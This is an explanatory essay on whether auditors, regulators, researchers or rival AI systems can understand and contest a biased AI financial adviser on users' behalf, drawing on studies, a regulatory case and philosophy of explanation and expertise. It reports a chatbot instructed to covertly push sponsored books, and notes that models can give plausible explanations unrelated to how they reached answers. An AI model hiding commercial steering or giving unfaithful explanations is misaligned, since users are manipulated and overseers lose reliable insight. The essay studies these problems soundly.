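# Can auditors, regulators or rival AI systems understand an AI adviser on behalf of the people it advises?

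## What it means for someone else to understand an AI adviser for you

An AI adviser is an AI system that people consult about what to believe or do. Most of its users cannot judge how it arrives at its answers, and few would have time to learn even if the company behind it published everything. One possible remedy is for an intermediary, who could be an auditor, a regulator, a researcher or a second AI system, to examine the adviser for them. Such dependence is ordinary. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that nobody can master every subject, so everyone relies on the word of scientists, journalists and other experts.

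Many people already use AI for financial advice. A Gallup poll of 5,075 US adults in spring 2026, covered in Commercial Record's *Adults Using AI for Financial Help, But Few Trust It* (2026), found that about one in five of those who had sought financial advice in the past year had turned to AI, although only 3% of all adults trusted it "a great deal". Some act on the advice. WLRN's *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?* (2026) describes David Kendrick, an IT manager in Ohio, who asked ChatGPT whether to put more of a pay rise towards clearing debt or towards a Roth IRA, a US retirement account. ChatGPT suggested the Roth IRA, and he did so.

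### A small lean in retirement advice

In an invented example with invented numbers, a 35-year-old woman asks an AI adviser where to put $100,000 of retirement savings. Five providers sell nearly identical index funds, which hold the shares of a whole market. The funds differ slightly in charges and service, and an unbiased adviser would recommend each in about 20% of such conversations. This adviser recommends one provider's fund in 30%. That fund charges 0.2% a year, while the cheapest charges 0.1%. If the market returns 5% a year before charges, a saver in the cheapest fund would have about $420,000 after thirty years, and a saver in the favoured fund would have nearly $12,000 less.

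Each answer is defensible on its own, because the fund is sound and the provider well known. Suppose the saver starts with a one-in-ten suspicion that the adviser favours this provider. A biased adviser would recommend the fund 30% of the time and an unbiased one 20%, so one recommendation should raise her suspicion only to one in seven. Asking again hardly helps, because if she asked ten times, an unbiased adviser would still have about a one-in-three chance of naming the fund three or more times.

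Real chatbots are at least this variable. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) asked several AI services 117 shopping questions, three times each. Two ChatGPT answers to the same question had, on average, only 18% of their recommended products in common. The true overlap is slightly higher, because one phone can appear under two names. A saver who asks twice and gets two different funds can't tell from that alone whether the adviser is biased, because an honest adviser's answers also vary.

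Someone who sees 1,000 comparable conversations is far better placed to detect a lean. With no lean, the fund should come up about 200 times, and chance would seldom push the count past 240, so a count of 300 would leave little doubt. *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (Zhi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied this kind of counting to more than 550,000 investment answers from seven models, all since superseded, and found steady preferences for particular products. Microsoft was among the top three shares by amount of money recommended in every model. Rewording the prompt, including adding an instruction to be fair, barely reduced the concentration. Other patterns are invisible to a single user because each user sees only the advice given to someone like them. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) found that the recommendations of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, varied systematically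 with the user's gender and financial literacy.

Even a stronger push can go unnoticed. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied 2,012 people choosing an e-book, after secretly marking a random fifth of the books as sponsored. When they told a chatbot to promote those books and hide that it was doing so, 40.7% of its users chose one, compared with 22.4% of people who used an ordinary search page. Only 14.6% of the chatbot's users reported noticing any bias. This push was much larger than the one in the retirement example, though savers may take more care over a pension than over a cheap e-book.

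OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* states that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." That may well be true, but the saver can't check it from what she sees on her screen.

### Five terms

*Influence* is a change that the adviser causes in a person's beliefs, aims or choices. It isn't always bad. According to *AI Financial Advice*, people who followed GPT-5.2's advice would hold larger savings buffers and invest more broadly, in line with standard economic theory. The problem in the retirement example is influence that the saver would object to if she knew about it.

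*Opacity* is a person's inability to know how a system reaches its answers. Secrecy can cause it, as when a company keeps its instructions to the model private. Complexity can also cause it. Marchal and colleagues note that how current models weigh conflicting sources remains largely obscure even to specialists. Another possible cause is the person's own lack of expertise in finance or computing. A law can end secrecy, but it cannot make a model simple or give the person that expertise. The person also can't rely on the adviser to explain itself, because models can produce a plausible explanation for an answer they reached in some other way.

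*Deference* means accepting a judgement because of who gives it, without following the reasons. A saver can defer to an AI adviser, or to an auditor who vouches for it. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) compared reactions to advice across eight personal-finance scenarios and concluded that naming the source affects how people rate the advice.

Advice is *contestable* when someone can make an informed challenge to it, and that challenge will be heard and can lead to a correction. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, argue that people need a way to object and a process for reviewing the objection, as well as an explanation. European data protection law gives people a right to contest decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. Advice fits this model badly because the saver gets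 a recommendation she is free to ignore and makes the decision herself, so there is no official decision to appeal against.

*Autonomy* means governing your own life by aims and reasons you can examine and endorse. The saver's aim is a secure old age. If a provider's profit margin partly explains her choice of fund, a reason she never examined helps shape her life, even though nobody forced her.

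### Four intermediaries and what each can see

An *auditor* uses tests and documents to examine the adviser against a stated question or standard, then reports the result. To look for the lean, an auditor would send the adviser the same retirement question many times, changing one detail at a time, and count the funds it recommends. Deb Raji, who studies algorithmic accountability, distinguishes outside auditors from a company's own in Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021). Internal audits usually take place before release, and companies rarely publish them. Outside auditors, such as journalists, academics or civil society groups, have no contract with the company and often represent the people affected, but companies can shut them out, and some have sued them.

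Even an auditor with good access can test a different version of the adviser from the one the public uses. Many audits use the developer interface, which lets programmers send questions automatically, because it is easier to control. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent identical questions through that interface and the public ChatGPT page a fraction of a second apart. The websites shown as sources overlapped by only 12% on average. The comparison does not show why, since the two channels may run different models, but an auditor who found no lean in the developer version could not safely promise the saver that the public version had none.

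A *regulator* can obtain information that a company would prefer to keep private. Under Article 72 of the Digital Services Act, an EU law on large online services, the European Commission may order a very large platform or search engine to give access to its databases and algorithms and to explain them, and may appoint outside experts to help. *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, a Commission notice of 31 August 2026, classed ChatGPT as a very large search engine, with additional duties to meet by January 2027. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) expect many of the questions this raises to be answered only as supervision proceeds. A regulator investigating the retirement lean could ask for contracts with the favoured provider, internal tests and the hidden instructions that accompany each conversation.

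Documents won't reveal a lean that nobody wrote down. Zhi and colleagues suspect that the preferences they found came from training data in which famous companies are over-represented, and an engineer at the company might be as surprised by such a preference as the saver. An *interpretability researcher* explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal workings. A language model computes its answers from a very large set of numbers. The researcher looks for patterns in that computation that correspond to, say, the provider's name, then alters them and checks whether the recommendation changes. In principle, this could reveal a lean that ordinary questions had not triggered. The researcher needs access to the model itself, which for the leading commercial systems requires the company's consent or a legal order.

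The *rival AI* is a second AI system that the saver asks to criticise the first one's answer. It is available when she decides, whereas auditors, regulators and researchers usually report weeks or years later, to someone else. Marchal and colleagues imagine an AI agent doing this during a meeting with a human broker, where it checks the advice for conflicts of interest and suggests questions to ask. But the rival AI has only the answer and whatever the saver has told it, not the adviser's contracts or the other 999 conversations. It may also share the adviser's preferences. If every model favours Microsoft, a second model will not flag a recommendation to buy Microsoft as odd.

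### The chain from understanding to correction

An intermediary's understanding is of no use to the saver while it stays in the intermediary's head. Five things have to happen before it helps her:

1. **Access.** The intermediary sees enough of the adviser to find the lean.
2. **Correct understanding.** The intermediary interprets the evidence rightly and measures it against a sound standard.
3. **Honest report.** The intermediary discloses what it found, including findings that embarrass whoever pays it.
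4. **Power to act.** The report reaches a person or body that can do something about it.
5. **Correction.** The adviser's behaviour changes, or those whom it misled get redress.

An intermediary can do one part of the work very well and still achieve nothing if another part fails. If each of the five requirements held 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold together only about a third of the time. In practice the requirements are not independent, since a company that resists giving access will probably resist correction too.

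To understand an AI adviser correctly, an auditor needs some idea of what good advice would be. The economist Laurence Kotlikoff told CBS News, for *Can AI help you figure out how much money you need*, that AI models learn from Wall Street's guidance, which he thinks serves the industry's wish to gather and keep clients' money. Other economists would defend much of that guidance. But if Kotlikoff is right, an auditor who checks the adviser against conventional industry advice will treat its most important fault as good advice.

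A US case against the broker Charles Schwab shows how a regulator can understand an automated adviser on clients' behalf and act on what it learns. From 2015 to 2018 Schwab ran a robo-adviser, a service that invests clients' money by set rules. The service kept part of each portfolio in cash, which Schwab moved to its own affiliated bank and lent out, keeping the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid to clients. Its advertising promised no hidden fees, and its disclosures attributed the amount of cash to a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology". The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates investment advisers, reported in *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022) that Schwab's internal analyses had shown the cash would leave clients with less money for the same risk under most market conditions.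 The regulator also had the power to bring charges, and three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million to the clients harmed, without admitting or denying the findings.

A client looking at her own account could see the cash but not the analyses, and without them the portfolio just looked cautious. The case strongly supports the idea that someone else's understanding can do what hers cannot, but it has limits as a precedent. The charges came three and a half years after the period they covered. The remedies the regulator announced dealt with payment and with what Schwab told its clients, and none required the portfolios to hold less cash. The most important limit is that Schwab had studied the effect of its own rule and kept the results. An AI adviser may have a lean that no one chose or measured, which would leave no internal analysis for a regulator to demand. Salvi and colleagues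 warn that even a deliberate lean is hard to audit without the system's objectives and logs.

### Understanding the system and understanding one answer

Of the 1,000 savers in the earlier example, 300 were recommended the favoured fund, and 200 of those would have received the same recommendation from an adviser with no lean. An auditor can therefore establish the lean beyond reasonable doubt and still be unable to tell any particular saver whether it affected her. If the lean only ever adds recommendations, the auditor can tell a saver who was recommended the fund only that there is a one in three chance the lean was responsible. The finding is enough to justify changing the adviser, and perhaps compensating the whole group, but it gives this woman little more than a reason to look again at what to do with her $100,000.

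The rival AI has the opposite limitation. It might find that another fund charges half as much, which is useful to the saver whether or not the adviser is biased. But one poor recommendation doesn't show a pattern, since an honest adviser also makes mistakes. Understanding the system is therefore no substitute for understanding one answer, or vice versa, and a promise that "experts have checked this AI" usually refers to the system, often an earlier version of it.

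To narrow the gap, Marchal and colleagues would like advisers to state, for each answer, the evidence they used, the weight they gave to conflicting sources and the conditions under which the conclusion would fail. An intermediary could then test the answer the saver received against its stated grounds. This works only if those grounds accurately reflect how the model reached the answer, and Marchal and colleagues concede that current models' written reasoning often does not.

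### Two questions about relying on intermediaries

Whether the chain makes the adviser's influence contestable is partly a factual question. The answer depends on what AI companies let outside evaluators see, what auditors can detect, whether they report it and whether companies respond. The question is also partly one of principle, and philosophers disagree about whether an explanation owed to one person may go to a representative instead.

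Even if the advice can be contested, the person who relies on the chain of auditors and regulators may not remain autonomous. Suppose an auditor finds that the adviser is biased, a regulator orders a correction and the adviser becomes even-handed, all without the saver knowing. Her savings are safer, but she still follows advice whose grounds she has not examined, and any reason she has to trust it now depends on an auditor and a regulator she cannot assess either. Whether that is a loss, or just how people have always relied on doctors and accountants, depends on what she can still question and whom she could turn to if the auditor were wrong.

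## Philosophical arguments on whether explanations may go to representatives

Suppose the saver asks the company behind the AI adviser why it recommended that fund, and the company won't tell her but offers to explain the whole system to a regulator. Whether that is good enough depends on why the company owes anyone an explanation. An explanation meant to let her argue her own case fails if it never reaches her, but a regulator may be the better audience if the purpose is to keep a powerful company within rules set by the public.

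### A duty to the political community

Seth Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, defends the public purpose of explanation. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they can't do the same in return. He argues that whether such power is acceptable depends not only on its results but also on how the powerful use it and who gave them the right, because power threatens individual freedom, equal standing between citizens and a community's control over its shared life. Limits and appeals protect people only if someone can tell whether the powerful comply with them. Lazar therefore proposes a publicity requirement, under which reasonably competent members of a community must be able to determine that those who govern them do so by proper procedures and with proper authority.

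Lazar illustrates this with a town that chooses a hundred litter constables by secret lottery and keeps no record. One of them orders a resident to pick up some litter. The constable was genuinely appointed but cannot prove it, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give him any authority.

On this view the duty to explain is owed mainly to the political community, and only partly to the person affected by a decision. If an official correctly refuses someone a benefit but had no authority to decide, that person may have no complaint of her own, though her fellow citizens do. The powerful need not explain every decision, as long as they could if asked. They may also explain a system instead of a single case, especially when each person has little at stake but the total is large. The retirement lean is an example. If a million savers with $100,000 each consulted the adviser, the lean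 would steer an extra 100,000 of them into the favoured fund. After thirty years, those 100,000 would together have about $1.2 billion less than if they had held the cheapest fund.

In an earlier draft, *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar considers the objection that some systems work only while their methods stay secret. Businesses that knew how a search engine ranks pages could game it, and a fund provider could game an AI adviser in the same way. He replies that this is mostly a reason not to explain a system to the people it judges, and that the community still has a claim to an explanation, which can be met by explaining the system to its representatives. For example, a military that uses AI should explain its decisions in a secure setting to the people the public has entrusted with oversight.

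That step is harder than it looks, because a competent citizen outside the secure room can't determine for herself that the military, or the AI company, is behaving properly. At best she can determine that someone she has reason to rely on has checked. The natural remedy is to apply the publicity requirement to the overseer too, so that citizens can find out who appointed it, what it may demand and whether it does its job. A regulator acting under a published law could meet that requirement, but an auditor whom the company chose and paid on secret terms would be in much the same position as the litter constable.

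### When accuracy may be enough

Lazar disputes the common view that accuracy matters more than explanation when the stakes are high. A patient would sensibly choose a treatment that doctors can't explain over a less effective one that they can, but Lazar argues that the same reasoning would excuse a wise dictator, whom people would still have good reason to overthrow. He adds that opacity is easier to accept in medicine because researchers can verify treatments in trials, patients in a well-functioning health system have good reasons to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients have aligned interests. He thinks these conditions are often absent when companies and governments exercise power through AI.

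The point about dictators applies only weakly to an AI adviser, because people can stop consulting an adviser more easily than they can escape a dictator. The three features matter more, and an AI adviser has them only in part.

Auditors can use *empirical verification* for some of what matters. They can count recommendations and compare charges, and Salvi and colleagues measured a hidden push in their e-book study. But it may take thirty years to find out whether retirement advice was good, and by then the company will have replaced the model many times.

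*Trust*, in Lazar's sense, requires good reasons, not just a feeling of confidence. In medicine those reasons come largely from training, licensing and liability, but a chatbot has no licence that could be revoked.

Whether the company and the saver have *aligned interests* depends on how the company makes money. A subscription business has a reason to keep savers happy, which isn't always the same as advising them well, and a business paid by fund providers has a reason to favour those providers. The Schwab case shows that even a regulated firm can profit from a feature that costs its clients money.

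An intermediary could strengthen all three by running the tests, reading the contracts and giving savers a reason for trust that doesn't come from the company. So Lazar's reply doesn't rule out a saver relying on an adviser she doesn't understand. She would still need a way to know that the intermediary had done this.

### The individual's need to argue her own case

In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), Kate Vredenburgh argues that individuals have an interest in *informed self-advocacy*, the ability to put their interests to decision-makers, plan their conduct around the rules and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes. She illustrates its absence with Kafka's *The Trial*, whose hero can't avoid or contest punishment because he never learns the charge against him. She holds that people have a right to explanation if they need it to protect this interest and the burden on everyone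 else is tolerable.

She tests the argument on Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified for them, but every employer rejected him. All the applications involved a personality test, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Behm had a recent diagnosis of bipolar disorder. His father, a retired lawyer, complained to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that the companies had discriminated by using the tests.

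No employer had explained the rejections to Behm, so a critic could say that evidence of unfairness is enough, and that audits can supply it more cheaply than explanations. Vredenburgh replies that most applicants in Behm's position whose fathers are not lawyers would not have complained, because non-experts often can't see what is wrong with using a particular piece of information. Someone who learns that an employer rejected her over her credit score may not know that the employer was using the score to judge her trustworthiness, or that it is doubtful evidence of trustworthiness. To contest the decision, she needs the reasons that are supposed to justify it.

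This argument is a good reply to the view that auditors can publish their results and leave the public to act on them. It does less to show that each person must receive an explanation. Kyle Behm's father, a lawyer, managed to file a complaint based on a single test score, and what others in Kyle's position lack is a lawyer in the family.

Vredenburgh concludes that experts should have a large role. She argues that a simple explanation may be too vague to use, a detailed one may be too hard to understand for anyone who can't pay for help, and tailoring explanations to each person would cost too much. She proposes that decision-makers describe their rules, and the reasons for them, at a high level. That can be enough to expose a mistake, as it was with Robodebt, an Australian welfare scheme that issued false debts. People should also have free experts and advocates, like the caseworkers who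 tell welfare claimants which document is missing and help them claim what they are entitled to. An expert who hears from many people can also spot patterns, such as a test that shuts out many applicants like Behm. Some of these experts could be AI systems that answer people's questions. She finds this more acceptable where the decision distributes a benefit and each decision matters less, and would keep human experts for appeals and similar processes.

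An expert of this kind would help the saver. It could tell her that a cheaper fund tracks the same market, and perhaps that the adviser tends to favour well-known providers. But Vredenburgh recognises that a simplified account of a complex system can give people an illusion of understanding. An AI expert that made up a plausible reason for the recommendation would give the saver that illusion and make her less likely to ask anyone else.

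Vredenburgh also describes a way to trigger explanations without relying on the individual's suspicions. Under US discrimination law, an employer must justify a hiring practice once statistics show a troubling pattern. By one official rule of thumb, a pattern is troubling if a protected group's hiring rate is 80% or less of the most successful group's. In the savings example, the favoured fund comes up in 30% of conversations and each of the other four in 17.5%, which is 58% of the favoured fund's rate. Funds have no right to equal treatment, but a similar test could oblige the company to justify its adviser before any saver had noticed a problem.

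Other philosophers doubt that a right to explanation exists at all. Karlan and Kugelberg, in *No right to an explanation*, argue that such a right would be superfluous, impossible to obtain or not the best way to secure what its defenders want. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* recommends evaluating automated decisions by their outcomes instead. The retirement lean partly supports these critics, since an auditor can find it by counting recommendations, without knowing how the model works. However, the count doesn't reveal whether the company sold the preference or the model learned it from its training data. A regulator would need to know that before deciding whether to penalize the company or have the model repaired.

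### Justifying the system to a regulator

Gillis and Simons (2019), in *Explanation < Justification*, think the debate has focused on the wrong kind of explanation as well as the wrong audience. They imagine a driver, paralysed in a crash, who asks why it happened and receives a report on forces and molecules. The report is true, but the driver wants to know why a wheel came off a car that Ford had serviced the month before. Likewise, a tool that showed the saver how the recommendation would change if she were older or richer would not tell her why the company had built an adviser that favours one provider. Gillis and Simons worry that such tools suit large companies, because users may feel they have had an answer and stop asking why the companies built their systems as they did.

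They define accountability as a relationship in which one party must justify its conduct to another and may face a sanction if the justification is inadequate. A single user can rarely impose a sanction, so they want companies to justify their systems to well-resourced regulators first, and they value explanations to individuals only as a means to that end. Their reasons are mostly practical. People struggle with even simple disclosures, and bias often appears only in aggregate. Regulators also exist to act on wrongs that no individual would find worth pursuing. There is a precedent in mortgage lending, where a 1975 US law required lenders to disclose applications and their outcomes, which made it easier to win a discrimination claim against a lender.

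Gillis and Simons list questions that a company should have to answer, including what the system is for, how the company chose its training data and whether it considered the effect of using other data. Such questions can address unintended bias in an adviser's recommendations. A company that had never counted those recommendations would have no internal analysis to hand over, but it would have to admit that and explain why.

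Gillis and Simons mention the main weakness of this approach but put it aside. Regulators need not be democratic, and accountability bodies can create "veils of legitimacy that mask abuses", a phrase they quote from the political theorist Craig Borowiak. This is a central worry for the saver, because if the regulator accepts a poor justification, its approval gives her a reason to stop checking. She may then be worse off than if nobody had vouched for the adviser. The regulator may also judge the adviser by the industry standards that Kotlikoff criticises.

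### Contestation as protection against arbitrary power

Philip Pettit's republican theory offers some protection against a weak regulator because it doesn't rely on a single overseer. Republicans in this sense object to arbitrary power even when the people who hold it are kind. According to a lecture handout from Colorado State University (2025), a government is arbitrary if it can impose laws at its own will or judgement, regardless of what others want, and the broad reason to value democracy is that it protects people from such government.

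In a keynote handout for a Royal Society of New South Wales forum, Pettit (2024) takes the Roman republic as a model. Besides electing officials, Roman citizens could appeal to tribunes or popular assemblies against abuse, protest in the forum, and get one official to act against another. He calls this arrangement polycentric because it had many centres of power and many channels for controlling that power.

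A citizen could bring a grievance to a tribune, who acted as a representative, so the citizen kept an active part in the challenge. The saver's equivalent would be an ombudsman who takes complaints about AI advice. If the ombudsman did nothing, the saver could turn to journalists, outside auditors and rival AI systems.

Republicans would also expect more of an audit. Suppose an auditor finds no lean in March, but the company could introduce one in April without anyone noticing. For a republican, the saver is already exposed to arbitrary power, even if the company never uses it, so the republican would want someone to have a continuing power to look again and object. Lazar rejects this view of freedom. He thinks nobody can eliminate the possibility of interference, or should try to, and that protection from wrongful interference and the risk of it is what matters. On his account, a good audit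 in March followed by a low risk of change would be valuable.

A bias that came from training data fits the idea of arbitrary power less well, because nobody intended it. But the company still decides, at its own discretion, whether to look for it and whether to remove it.

### Who may contest an AI system

Researchers who design contestable AI systems face the same issue in practice, because they have to decide who can lodge a challenge. Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024) reviewed the proposals in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*. Several authors want the people affected by a decision to contest it themselves. Others would allow a third-party representative, a group acting together, a professional or a regulator. The challenger was human in every proposal, but Leofante and colleagues argue that another AI system could also lodge a challenge, provided it can give grounds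 for its objection.

They also separate challenges to an output from challenges to the reasoning behind it or to the model as a whole. A loan applicant can object to a refusal whatever the reason for it, but objecting to the reasoning or the model requires an explanation. In the savings case, the saver or a rival AI could object to the recommendation because a cheaper fund does the same job. The lean belongs to the model as a whole, so if a regulator challenges it, the saver can still dispute the advice she received.

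Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025), in *Two Means to an End Goal*, interviewed 14 experts on AI regulation and design, using a French algorithm for detecting welfare fraud as a case. The participants considered collective action more effective than individual challenges, which they thought mainly serve the individual and have less potential to change a system. One said that people cannot properly exercise the right to contest without assistance. The researchers found some of the experts through their own networks. The study records expert opinion about public-sector systems, so it can't show how often collective challenges succeed, but it suggests that people who work on these rules already expect many users to need a representative.

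### When a person may ignore the advice

Most of these arguments concern decisions imposed on people, such as rejecting a job application or refusing a benefit. The saver, however, can ignore the adviser's recommendation, which weakens the case that the company owes her, or anyone, an explanation.

Lazar limits the publicity requirement to high-stakes power that governs people, which means setting, implementing and enforcing an institution's norms. Recommending a fund doesn't enforce a norm, but he also counts control over people's "information diet" as governing, so the requirement might cover an adviser that largely determined which funds millions of people heard about. Vredenburgh limits the right she defends to hierarchical institutions that people can't avoid, including private ones whose benefits are too important to forgo. People can still save for retirement without asking a chatbot,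 but her argument would apply much more directly if most employers and banks offered pension guidance only through AI.

The freedom to ignore advice protects people mainly against influence they can recognise, and few of the chatbot's users in the e-book study reported noticing its bias. Lazar argues that users' consent to a platform's terms has moral force only if they have a reasonable alternative, and that uninformed consent is doubtful. The saver could turn to human advisers or other chatbots, but she has no particular reason to do so while her adviser's bias is hidden.

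Complaints also can't be relied on to prompt action when influence is hidden. Behm knew that employers had rejected him, but the saver gets a polite and sensible answer, so she has no reason to go to an ombudsman or a free advocate. Someone therefore has to monitor an advice system without waiting for a complaint, which favours the regulator that Gillis and Simons have in mind.

A regulator can do less for a saver who took bad advice than a court can do for someone wrongly refused a benefit. The court can order the agency to pay, and the claimant doesn't need to understand the error. The regulator can make the company repair the adviser or pay compensation, but the saver's money stays in the fund the adviser favoured until she moves it. Somebody has to tell her that the adviser recommended this fund too often and that she should compare its charges. An explanation of an AI adviser can go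 to a representative first, but the person who took the advice still needs to receive a part of it that she can use.

### What the authors would require of a representative

None of the four positions requires everyone to personally understand the systems that affect them. Lazar, Vredenburgh, and Gillis and Simons all want to know the rules a system applies and its makers' reasons, and none thinks a technical description of the model is enough. They also agree that understanding without power achieves little. Gillis and Simons require an overseer that can impose sanctions, Vredenburgh points out that an explanation can't overturn a decision that can't be appealed, and Lazar wants people or their representatives to be able to replace those who break the rules. Pettit's tribunes likewise gave citizens somewhere to take complaints of abuse.

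They disagree about what the saver may do when her representative gets it wrong. Suppose the regulator accepts the company's justification for favouring the fund, but she does not. For Lazar, she objects mainly as a citizen, so she can demand that the regulator answer to the public but can't insist on a personal account. Gillis and Simons want regulators to have enough information, resources and power to avoid such errors, but don't settle who would correct them. Vredenburgh would want her to have a free advocate to press her objection, provided the adviser had become so hard to avoid that the right applied. Pettit's model would give her another official to appeal to and a public forum where she could complain about both.

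## Philosophical arguments on whether deferring to an intermediary preserves autonomy

Suppose an auditor tests the AI adviser and publishes a report that it found no fault. The saver can't tell whether the report is any good, because she doesn't know how many conversations an auditor needs to detect bias, or whether this auditor tested the version she uses. She turned to the auditor because she couldn't judge the adviser, but she can't judge the auditor either, so her dependence seems to have moved to someone else without shrinking.

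A person who can't judge the auditor of her AI adviser could look for a second auditor to check the first, but she would be no better at judging the second, or a third. If autonomy means living by reasons one can examine, approvals she can't examine add nothing to it, and having more of them may make her less inclined to ask questions. Economists try to stop this regress with incentives that reward honest reporting, but then she has to take someone's word that the incentives work.

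### Dependence that nobody can avoid

John Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, grants most of this. A patient can ask several doctors about a cardiologist, but in doing so, he writes, the patient has "only extended and refined this reliance" on experts. He denies that the reliance is irrational. He argues that a layperson can have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe something. The layperson's reasons concern the expert, for example that she has carried out a proper inquiry, and are not evidence for the claim itself. So the saver can rationally believe that the adviser has no lean without seeing the counts, if she has good reason to think that a competent auditor did the counting.

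Hardwig adds that a chain of such appeals is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence. If the regulator relied on the auditor, and the auditor relied on the company's assurances, then nobody has checked the AI adviser for bias, and adding more approvals doesn't fix that.

He argues that someone who insisted on judging everything for herself would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than someone who deferred. Experts depend on one another too. He describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how a given number in it had been worked out. A person can still choose a few subjects in which to think for herself. The saver could spend an afternoon learning how fund charges work and leave the testing of language models to others.

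Hardwig admits that this defence has a drawback. He thinks a layperson may raise objections but must let the experts decide whether they are good, even if an objection still seems good to her after they reject it. That would make advice much less contestable, because the auditor would always decide whether the saver's objections were good. He makes an exception when she has grounds to think that the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying or is protecting colleagues. Such suspicions matter more for laypeople than for fellow experts, who can test a biased colleague's arguments for themselves. The saver has grounds for suspicion of this kind if the AI company pays the auditor.

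### Five sources of evidence about experts

In *Experts*, Alvin Goldman (2001) argues that a layperson's trust need not be as blind as Hardwig suggests. He asks how a novice could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree, without becoming an expert herself. The saver has this problem if a rival AI disputes the adviser's recommendation, or if an auditor reports that the adviser is biased and the company denies it. Goldman considers five kinds of evidence a novice might use, and AI affects each differently.

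She could listen to the experts' *arguments*. Even if she can't assess their content, she may notice that one side answers every point while the other doesn't, which Goldman counts as a modest sign of expertise. He gives much less weight to quick, smooth replies, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses can produce them too. These signs lose most of their value with AI systems, since a chatbot can answer any objection fluently within seconds whether or not it is right. How well people judge such exchanges between two AI systems is an empirical question.

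She could look for *agreement* among other experts. Goldman shows with probability theory why numbers alone prove little. Suppose that the saver thinks the recommended fund is as likely to be a good choice as a poor one, and that the adviser would recommend it 80% of the time if it were good and 40% if it were poor. The recommendation raises her confidence to two in three. She then asks a rival AI, which agrees. The weight of its agreement depends on this ratio:

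P(rival agrees, given that the adviser recommends the fund and it is good) ÷ P(rival agrees, given that the adviser recommends the fund and it is poor)

If the rival AI agrees with the adviser 90% of the time whether the fund is good or poor, the ratio is 1 and her confidence should stay at two in three. If it agrees 90% of the time when the fund is good but only 30% when it is poor, the ratio is 3 and her confidence should rise to 86%. Goldman compares the useless kind of agreement to that of a guru's followers, who believe whatever the guru believes. He also notes that experts who never influence each other directly have often learned from the same people. The same may be true of AI models trained on overlapping texts, as their common preference for Microsoft suggests.

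In *When experts disagree*, David Coady replies that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions is not always true and that Goldman's formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. Even if Coady is right and a dependent opinion sometimes counts as additional evidence, the saver would want to know how often the two systems are wrong together. An auditor could measure this with thousands of test questions.

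*Credentials* and other appraisals by experts are more useful for judging auditors than chatbots. An auditor may hold a professional qualification or work for an accredited firm. But Goldman points out that credentials ultimately depend on agreement with whoever awards them, so the saver would have to know which accrediting bodies deserve respect. Few people outside a field as new as AI auditing would know that.

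Evidence of *interests and biases* holds up best. Goldman cites an analysis of published studies of new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug company sponsors. A reader could use that fact without knowing any oncology. Similarly, the saver can ask who chose and paid the auditor, and whether the adviser's owner earns money from fund providers. The answers won't help detect a bias that nobody intended, or one that a whole profession shares, such as auditors' wish to keep AI companies as clients.

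Goldman thinks a *track record* may be the best evidence of expertise. Only an expert can work out today whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day can see whether it happens. Someone who is repeatedly right about such things has shown her expertise to people who don't share it. Track records are less useful for judging retirement advice, because its results come too late. An auditor's warnings can be confirmed sooner, for instance if the company investigates and finds the lean.

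An auditor's report that finds no faults is harder to check than one that lists some. Neil Levy (2024) makes a similar point in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, where he notes that a driver can tell that the brake pads her mechanic fitted work, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. Likewise, the public can see some of the faults an auditor found but seldom learns of those it missed, unless someone has tested the auditor on faults planted in advance.

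### Public signs of trustworthiness

Goldman calls his conclusion mixed, and ends by asking what kinds of intermediary might help replace blind trust with justified belief. Elizabeth Anderson is more hopeful in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), arguing that anyone with a high-school education and access to the web can judge which scientists to believe, even if they can't judge the science itself.

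People can assess experts' competence by looking at their training, publications and recognition by others in the field. Signs of dishonesty include conflicts of interest, faked data and misleading selections of evidence. Anderson also wants experts to answer their critics. In her example, an opponent of evolution claims that no transitional fossils exist, a palaeontologist describes a series of fossils leading to modern whales, and the opponent repeats the claim. A listener who knows nothing about fossils can tell that the opponent hasn't answered. Finally, people can check whether trustworthy experts agree. Starting from Wikipedia, Anderson easily found a survey of climate research in which 75% of papers accepted human-caused warming, 25% took no position and none rejected it.

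Several of these signs would also help people judge auditors. A journalist could check whether an auditor publishes its methods, lets others repeat its tests and responds when someone else finds a bias it missed. An auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement would do badly on all three, even if it were honest.

Consensus is much harder to use as a test for AI advisers. Thousands of scientists have studied the climate for decades, whereas a particular version of a chatbot may have one auditor and be gone within months. Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement until a consensus forms, but the saver has to put her money somewhere in the meantime.

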